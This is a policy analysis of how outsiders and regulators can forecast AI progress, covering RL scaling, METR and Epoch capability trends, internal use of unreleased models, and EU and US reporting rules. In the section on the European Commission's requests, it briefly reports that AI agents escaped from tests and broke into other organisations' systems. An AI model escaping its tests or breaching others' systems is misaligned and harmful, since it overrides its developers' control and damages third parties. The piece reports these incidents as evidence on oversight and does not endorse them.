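The slope might have been shallow in early RL runs in particular because answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's steadily did. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps completed, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be with answers of constant length. A developer that kept answers short could get a steeper slope but might lose some of the benefit of long reasoning.

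Ord connects the poor scaling to how little information RL gets from each answer. He estimates that RL training gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. But a constant disadvantage would only shift the curve to the right. The curve gets shallower only if the disadvantage grows during training, as it does when answers get longer.

Comparisons between released models may also fail to isolate the effect of RL. Ord argues that when developers first turned ordinary models into reasoning models, most of the improvement came from reasoning at greater length. As evidence, he compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with its reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. With equal numbers of tokens, the reasoning model did only slightly better, and it gained much more by using about 30 times as many. However, Ord can say only that the second model was "likely derived" from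 the first. If Anthropic also changed the base model, the small gain at equal length combines the effects of RL and pre-training. The comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 have the same weakness.

Changes in training settings can mislead in a similar way. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit on answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. If DeepSeek hadn't explained the change, readers of the chart might have mistaken the jump for a sudden improvement in the returns to RL compute.

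Ord's best defence is that several kinds of evidence agree. Changes of base model could distort the comparison between o1 and o3, but they are much less likely to explain the slope of o1's own training chart, which presumably follows a single model. The chart of scores against tokens also gives a similar answer. This evidence doesn't rule out a steeper slope with newer recipes, because all the charts come from one company's first few reasoning models.

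Another objection is that RL lets models solve problems that their predecessors couldn't have solved with any amount of inference compute. Ord largely agrees, since he credits RL with making much longer reasoning productive, but he is concerned that customers must pay for that reasoning every time they use the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year.

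In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord said he was describing the limits of current methods, which a new way of scaling compute might replace. He expected compute scaling's boost to AI progress to fall by about half, not disappear.

### Did cheap RL scaling end?

In October 2025 Ord predicted that developers might get one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 by scaling RL another tenfold, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the November version of the essay he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. That version also adds the relabelled o1 chart, but he couldn't have worked out from its relative values how much room was left for further scaling.

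By February 2026 he thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and that developers could afford another tenfold after that, as the pre-training of GPT-4.5 had shown. In the discussion thread, he wrote that he expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one only in 2027 or later.

These versions make different predictions about 2026. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every four to seven months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, it would have completed one more tenfold increase by March 2026 at the latest, and a second by October. Measured capabilities were still rising in September 2026, at close to their earlier pace. That counts somewhat against the October version, which left room for only one more jump. It is weak evidence about the November version and can't yet test the forecast for 2027.

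Even the October version could still be right, because it concerned the cost of RL and not AI progress as a whole. Testing it directly requires knowing how RL compute compared with pre-training compute in the models of 2026. Neither Meta's chart for Muse Spark nor Microsoft AI's technical report gives that ratio. If Ord was right in February that a tenfold gap remained, and if RL compute and the frontier kept growing at the rates Epoch AI used, RL would have caught up around July 2026. The 15-month case, counted from o3's release, gives the same date. But Ord's tenfold gap was a judgement, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

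Outsiders can learn something about how much inference compute contributed to recent gains by running the same model with different amounts of reasoning, counting the tokens and comparing the results with those of older models. Epoch AI did this with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same accuracy with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Longer reasoning can't explain that improvement, since the newer model used far fewer tokens.

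Outsiders can't tell what explains OpenAI's gain. OpenAI might have used more RL compute, a better RL algorithm, better training problems or a stronger base model. It might also have trained the model on a larger model's answers. The same uncertainty applies to the gains of 2026, and how those gains continue depends on which explanation is right. Gains from cheap increases in RL compute should slow once RL costs as much as pre-training, whereas gains from better algorithms or training problems could continue on the same budget. Gains from pre-training would depend on how many chips developers can buy and how much good text remains.

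Benchmarks may also exaggerate how broad the gains are. Ord notes that RL mainly improves skills that have checkable results and that companies care enough about to train for, and benchmarks tend to test the same skills.

To separate the causes, a researcher would need the base model's scores before RL, the amount of RL compute, and the finished model's scores at a fixed number of tokens. For the leading closed models, outsiders can usually measure only the last of these.

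## Whether measured capability trends warn in time

Forecasters who can't see a developer's training curves can still extrapolate from the test results of released models. But a trend that formed under one training paradigm may not hold under the next, and outsiders can't add a new model's results to the trend until they can use the model.

### Forecasting from test results

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. It has a suite of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it has paid skilled people to do the work and timed them. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, staff run each agent six times on every task and fit a logistic curve to the results. The curve has the form

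p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, both invented values, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and reports that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

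Most benchmarks can't support a trend that long, because models reach the top of them within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's answer is its Capabilities Index, which joins many benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a model has been tested on both an old benchmark and a harder new one, its scores help researchers compare models that were tested on only one of them. The units of the combined scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends.

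*General capability*, an online essay, compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. Ten points near the top may not represent the same improvement as ten points lower down, so a speed-up on this scale might look smaller or larger on another. METR's measure has a more natural unit, the hour, but covers a narrower range of work.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of hacking tasks in a similar way. Academic researchers have also tried to connect such results to training compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto fitted scaling laws to about a hundred public models rather than training their own. They found that a few underlying capabilities account for most of the differences in benchmark scores, and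 that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. They could also predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent from simpler tests. The paper came out in May 2024, four months before OpenAI announced o1.

### When reasoning models arrived

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. It reported the change at the end of 2025. The data include Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, so the report came at least 19 months after the change.

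Part of the delay arose because the index did not exist until 2025. With today's version, an analyst could have noticed an unusual jump much sooner. Epoch AI now gives o1-mini, from September 2024, a score of 136.6 and the full o1, from that December, 142.7. A six-point gain would have taken nine months at the old rate, and the 90% intervals of the two scores don't overlap. But two scores aren't enough to tell whether a jump will lead to faster growth. The old and new rates differ by 7 points a year, and a single score is typically uncertain by two or three points either way, so telling the rates apart would have taken about another half year of releases.

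The date of the change also depends on the method. Epoch AI's search for accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, though it acknowledges that real changes may be more gradual. In another analysis, it fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed an acceleration, and separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted those three best. On the Capabilities Index, reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024 and other models have gained 6. A forecaster who extended the old line that month would have been roughly right about models without reasoning but would have badly underestimated progress at the frontier.

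In March 2025, METR's paper noted that the growth of time horizons may have sped up since 2024. Epoch AI later put the acceleration at 40% and dated it to October 2024, about five months before METR raised the possibility. In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks and gave a firmer figure, a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). That figure still rested on fewer models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 it had measured before.

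It took nearly a year after o1's release to work out how much the new paradigm improved performance. In an essay, Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-curve relating the compute and scores of OpenAI's earlier models, found the compute at which that curve reached o1's score, and divided by GPT-4o's compute. The result was about nine times on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and on the order of ten times on two mathematics tests. A comparison of two Claude models gave a range from no gain to a hundredfold gain, with a central estimate again around ten. Longer answers and reasoning training contributed about equally.

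A compute-based forecast would have badly underestimated these gains. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. Someone using a pre-training scaling law would have expected the improvement that comes from 1.2 times the compute, but the actual improvement was what ten times the compute would have brought. The relationships Ruan and colleagues found between scores on different tests were less vulnerable to this error, but they could also shift because the gains were uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on a test of locating photographs barely changed while mathematics scores rose sharply.

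OpenAI published o1's scores on the day it announced the model, so outsiders could see immediately that it was better, but they had no way to tell how large the gain was in general or whether more would follow.

Forecasters had similar trouble with cyber capability in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later revised that to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026), and the next models it tested exceeded both trends. The revision raised the implied yearly growth in task length from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold, so anyone who had planned a year ahead on the older figure would have prepared for tasks half as long as even the revised trend implied.

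### How the newer trends did in 2026

Once the faster trends were known, extending them gave good forecasts for a time. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025. Adding 15 points a year, the faster rate, gives 166 by early September 2026, while adding 8 a year gives 160. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, at 167, one point above the forecast from the faster rate.

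METR's measure supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 16 hours takes just over three doublings. If each doubling took seven months, models would have reached 16 hours in February 2027. At five months, roughly what a 40% acceleration implies, they would have reached it in August 2026, and at four months, around the end of April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR estimated at least 16 hours, on 7 April 2026. Extrapolating the trend since 2024 therefore gave a much more accurate date than extrapolating the full series, but forecasters in 2025 had to decide how much weight to give a few recent models.

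Experts using their own judgement seem to have predicted progress less accurately than the trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded that the median expert it surveyed was substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. The forecasts of scores on the MATH benchmark that Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 were also too low.

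The trend line has looked less reliable since September. Globaia reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. A trend of 15 points a year would have predicted about 169, so the model was about four months ahead. This lead may be noise, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, and old scores can move by several points. GPT-4's score was almost 126 in an earlier edition and is 122 on Globaia's chart, a shift nearly as large as Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the trend. It will take several more releases to show whether the slope has changed again.

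### When models outgrow the tests

On 8 May 2026 METR added Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When an agent succeeds at nearly every task in the suite, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, so small changes in the results can change the estimate a lot.

METR's update log lists no new models between that date and August, when Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 still had no time horizons. In June METR did publish figures for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but said they were not robust. Globaia's chart of time horizons in November still ended in April. If horizons had kept doubling every four months from 16 hours, they would have reached 64 hours by December 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether they did. So the measure that gave the earliest public hint of the last acceleration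 has been of little use for detecting another.

New tasks make measurement possible again but make old and new figures harder to compare. METR has estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes and, in January 2026, after it changed the tasks, at 3 hours and 34 minutes. In March it corrected an error that had raised some recent figures by up to a fifth. At a four-month doubling time, the difference between the two GPT-5 estimates equals more than two months of progress, which is a lot for estimating when a threshold will be crossed.

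Harder tests exist in some areas. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that GPT-5.5 could complete the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. A single long exercise can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't provide the earlier results that someone might have used to predict the crossing.

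METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged their work as a whole. A rising horizon may therefore suggest that agents will be able to do a given kind of real work sooner than they actually will. This is less reassuring for regulators worried about hacking or automated research, because those consist largely of tasks with checkable results.

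### Measured after the staff have started

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and often publishes later. It added o3 to its chart on the day OpenAI released the model, and Claude Opus 4.6 after 15 days. It added Mythos Preview 31 days after Anthropic announced it, and Gemini 3 Pro 77 days after release. METR doesn't promise to cover every important model.

Lead time, though, ends when the developer first uses a model internally, so a measurement on release day is already late. The dates of first internal use are mostly unknown, but the dates when evaluators were testing a model or staff were working on it set a minimum for the delay before release, because the model must have existed by then.

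| Model | A working version existed by | Outsiders published a measurement | Delay of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026, when METR tested an early version | 8 May 2026 (METR) | 5 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, when OpenAI paused some internal work with it | 3 September 2026 (ARC Prize) | 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 2026, when training ended | 5 November 2026 (METR) | 14 weeks |

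Measuring the model itself gave no lead time in any of these cases. Any warning came from the trend across its predecessors or from the developer. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Astra reaching the "critical" level for cyber capability in its safety framework, and began releasing the model to selected organisations on 3 September. That gave companies and governments 27 days to prepare for the use of Astra outside OpenAI, whose staff were already working with it.

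Anthropic gave defenders a different kind of warning when it chose to publish what Mythos Preview could do while restricting access to the model. Within weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which many more people could use and which the UK institute found nearly as capable at carrying out a cyberattack. Defenders who took Anthropic's announcement seriously had that short time to prepare.

The last row of the table is the most troubling for forecasters. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. METR learned their scores because Anthropic gave it access, and it reported them under codenames. Without that access, outsiders would have had to wait for Anthropic to release the models, which it might never have done.

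For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether developers would release models that can do AI research, ten expected developers to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers. On a broader count, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. These proportions are only indicative, because the group was small, drawn from 182 invitations, and a Claude model sorted the answers into categories.

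Twelve interviewees mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors as a reason to hold models back, and ten pointed out that chips serving customers can't also run experiments. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Ten mentioned the need for revenue and investment as a reason to sell. What developers have done in 2026 fits both arguments, since they have held some models back and sold others within weeks. But even a company that eventually sells every model can use each one itself first, and a few months of that is enough to cancel the warning from public tests.

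### Developers' reports of their own pace

Developers can report on internal models that outsiders can't measure, and Anthropic has gone furthest in doing so. It divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each month how much of each kind Claude did, on a scale from no AI to full automation. According to Globaia, the share of work that Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task and a person approves the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 12% in May and 26% in August. Anthropic published the August figure on 17 September, so outsiders saw it when it was only weeks old.

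Claude made the ratings, which exactly matched those of Anthropic's staff 59% of the time, while two members of staff exactly matched each other only 35% of the time. This suggests that Claude is a reasonable substitute for a human rater, but that the quantity being estimated is vague. The index also measures who does the work, which is only weak evidence of how much faster the work gets done.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put that number into several standard economic models, and each implied that the average researcher's output had more than doubled. He assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before. Colleagues at METR disagreed with his modelling. Even if researchers' output did double, the company's progress might not, because it also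 depends on compute for experiments.

Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a survey with too few respondents and coarse questions. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

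Benchmark scores for internal models are the closest internal equivalent to the public trend, and the two differed. METR had access to Anthropic's data from mid-August to late October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. On Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

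If the public frontier had sped up as much at the same time, Epoch AI's index would have stood near 177 in September 2026, not 167. The difference has two plausible explanations, with opposite implications for early warning. Anthropic may have been catching up with rivals, in which case the frontier as a whole sped up less and the public trend was about right. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Alternatively, the most capable models may have been ones the public couldn't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the results from public models alone could be explained by one jump, at Mythos, with no other change of pace. He argues that the internal models rule this out. The internal models also raised the estimate from 1.7, in the safety document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

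The starting date also matters, because the estimate depends on few models. After Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated a speed-up of 1.86 times if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6, the next model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell at that stage. He also looked at leading developers' revenue, which had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Revenue can be measured without access to models, but it follows their release, and its growth partly reflects one fast-growing company becoming a larger share of the total.

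METR's result surprised people who study the subject full time. In August 2026, even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had given such a fast pace less than a 4% chance. Mowshowitz recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt's estimate was fair if the true figure is at the bottom of METR's range.

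A developer's public summary can also sound more certain than its private analysis. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. A private version, which METR read, was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under a twofold speedup and called exceeding twofold plausible, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it mattered to a reader trying to tell whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold.

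Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the threshold already. METR published that judgement on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July.

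Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers have to take METR's word that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and that AI assistance probably accounts for about 80% of it, a figure METR considers very uncertain. METR examined only Anthropic, so readers also can't compare it with its rivals.

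Globaia summarises two readings that fit the published numbers equally well. If the speed-up was a single jump, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model predicts four to five years' worth. A trend line can't show which reading is right until 2027 is well under way. The missing data on what produced the recent gains might show it sooner. METR saw some of that data, including measures of RL and the compute spent in each area of training.

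## What governments and outside evaluators can already see

METR could study Anthropic's unreleased models only because Anthropic agreed, but governments can sometimes demand information by law. To forecast from a scaling curve, officials would need to know how much compute a developer puts into RL, how performance rises with that compute, and what the developer expects from its next model. They would need this information before the developer's staff start using that model. As of December 2026, no law requires developers to report all three. The European Union comes closest, because developers that sign its code of practice must forecast when their models will reach the next level of risk.

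### What the European Commission learns before training

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins, because they have to plan and allocate it by then.

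This notice can come very early. In a hypothetical case, a developer completes its estimate on 1 January, notifies the Commission on 15 January, trains the model until September and lets its staff use it from October. The Commission then learns of the model more than eight months before staff start using it. But the notice contains little to forecast from, because it gives the total compute to two significant figures and describes how the developer estimated it, with no separate figure for RL. The guidelines also treat the developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, and they describe no second notification when more RL raises the total.

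In principle, the total includes RL, because developers must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A developer that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100, so the attempts that an RL system discards should presumably count too. But developers can leave out the compute for training reward models, for experiments that only taught their staff something, and for training any "parent" model that the new one learns from.

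Excluding parent models could leave a lot of RL compute out of the total. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models with RL and then trained MAI-Thinking-1 on their answers. Under the guidelines, a developer that did this would count the compute used to generate the answers but could apparently omit the compute used for the specialists' RL.

Even a complete compute total may hide rapid growth in RL, because the guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure. Suppose a developer pre-trains two successive models with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, and raises RL compute from 1% to 20% of pre-training compute. The reported total rises from 2.0 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the permitted error. But RL compute has grown 20-fold, which would add about 20 percentage points to the AIME score at the rate shown in OpenAI's o3 chart.

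The guidelines mention performance forecasts only for cases where a developer argues that its model, despite crossing the threshold, isn't among the most advanced. The developer should then submit actual or forecast benchmark results, "for example based on scaling analyses". At this stage, the Commission is therefore most likely to receive a scaling analysis from a developer that expects its model to be less capable than the most advanced ones.

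### Forecasts in the Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's safety duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that decline must show that they comply another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Meta said it would not, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported.

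Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework that divides the main risks into tiers, which the signatory must define by measurable capabilities. For each of these risks, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's template for these frameworks, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), includes a place for the estimates.

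Of the current regimes, this requirement comes closest to early warning in the sense used here, and its deadlines are tight enough to make it useful. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a planned run will cross the threshold, and must approve its Framework within four weeks of that notification. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The forecast should therefore reach officials about seven weeks after the developer learns that the run will cross the threshold, when pre-training may have barely started.

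Officials may still find the forecast hard to use. Each developer chooses its own tiers, so "the next tier" can mean different things at different companies. The developer can base its dates on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers, and it doesn't have to submit a scaling curve. It must review the Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework has become inadequate. If models' time horizons double every four months, then by the time an estimate is a year old, models can complete tasks eight times as long as when it was made.

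Signatories also write a Model Report for each model. In it, they describe how they have used the model to develop other models, and outline the techniques they intend to use to develop it further over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. They must also explain any material change in the "systemic risk landscape". The first example Samwald and colleagues give of such a change is "scaling laws that suggest novel ways of improving model capabilities". A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it can't delay the information on these changes.

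If the Code had applied in September 2024, the returns to RL would have been an obvious thing for OpenAI to report when it released o1-preview. By the release of o3, RL was no longer novel, and OpenAI might reasonably have left out how much further it had scaled it. From reports that follow the Code's example, officials could learn of a new training paradigm but not how quickly a developer was exploiting it.

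The Model Report is also due only when the developer puts the model on the European market. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that staff "widely used" Mythos Preview in the later stages of its development. A report at release would have come well after the lead time ended.

### What the Commission has asked since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which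 seems to be the day the Commission publicly confirmed them.

One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duty to assess and reduce that risk. None of these descriptions mentions RL compute, scaling curves or when developers expect to reach the next risk tier, though the questions on risk may have touched on them.

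The next requests, to OpenAI and Anthropic, followed a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her explanation that developers themselves sometimes don't know what their agents have been doing. If officials can miss a break-in, they could easily miss a steeper training curve, because there is no victim to report it.

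OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the European Commission's requests by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the answers.

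The AI Office seems to track how fast AI is advancing. In November it presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's advisory forum, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Those tests would make officials less dependent on developers' own scores, but they can begin only once a model exists.

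### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls this a structural loophole because it leaves unclear whether the duties to test and document apply to the unreleased models that caused the summer's incidents.

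Kwon and Casper think the Act applies more broadly than this. It covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. A model that writes a company's code usually needs tools and access to its computers, so it would normally be part of a system. They also read the exemption for scientific research narrowly, and think it shouldn't cover using AI to speed up commercial development.

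A Commission official took a position between the two. According to Punto Informatico, the official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules while a model is being tested, but will if the model gets out and affects the EU market. That leaves it largely unclear whether the rules cover a model that has finished testing and is used every day by its developer's engineers. The argument for coverage also depends on where those engineers work, since Kwon and Casper are discussing internal use within the EU, and the best-known developers do much of their research in California. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

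For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly reports of serious incidents and the Framework, which describes the developer's processes in general terms. The developer has to submit the Model Report, which contains the detailed results, only when it markets the model. Officials could therefore have a forecast of when a dangerous capability will arrive but not be told when it does.

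### Reporting duties in the United States

The US government briefly had a rule similar to the EU's notification requirement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about current and planned training of models that used more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the models' parameters and how the models performed in safety tests. Officials would have learned about large runs in advance, though the order did not require a separate figure for RL. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

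California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, now serves some of the same purposes at state level. It also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Huxiu (虎嗅网) notes that compute from further training counts towards the total. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of their models. They must also send the state a confidential summary of their internal-use risk assessments every quarter.

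Officials who read these summaries may learn that a company is using a powerful model internally, which the public often can't find out. But the law doesn't require the summaries to include RL compute, performance curves or forecasts of the next model. Reporting can also be slow. If staff start using a model in early January, the state may not read about it until the end of March.

Kwon and Casper point out that the law requires developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't define "extensively". An internal model can also change continuously. If a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools throughout February, the model may be much more capable by March without any single change that the company considers large enough to disclose.

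New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to those in California's law. It also requires large developers to register with the state, which California does not, so officials will at least know whom to ask. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Of the two laws, only California's protects whistleblowers, and it covers only employees whose work involves the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher who sees an RL curve rising much faster than expected might not qualify.

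Illinois' SB 315 goes further in one respect, because it covers companies that develop models as well as those that deploy them. According to 虎嗅网, the main disclosure duties in the state laws still arise when a company deploys a model, and states oversee training only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and annual outside audits. An auditor could in principle read a company's training records, but an annual audit would be too slow if RL compute grows tenfold every few months.

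In September 2026 the White House announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These may improve how companies handle risk, but a federal official would not learn from any of them alone how a model was trained or what its developer expects next.

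### Why a compute threshold can miss a new training method

Legislators chose compute thresholds when developers were improving models mainly by scaling up pre-training. Developers can estimate compute in advance, and for several years it was a reasonable guide to which models would be the most capable. As late as July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* said that the EU's threshold captured all the frontier models then available.

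DeepSeek-R1 was arguably an exception already. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) named it among the most capable models of March 2025. Its pre-training and RL together took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about 3% of the threshold that Biden's order set and California later adopted. DeepSeek released R1 before the EU's duties took effect, but even under those duties it would not have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute. DeepSeek could have used more than 400 times as much RL compute and stayed below the EU's threshold.

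The largest developers all train models far beyond the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so officials learn nothing new when one of those models crosses it. Officials who see only the total training compute could miss a new method's early growth, as they could have missed the early growth of reinforcement learning.

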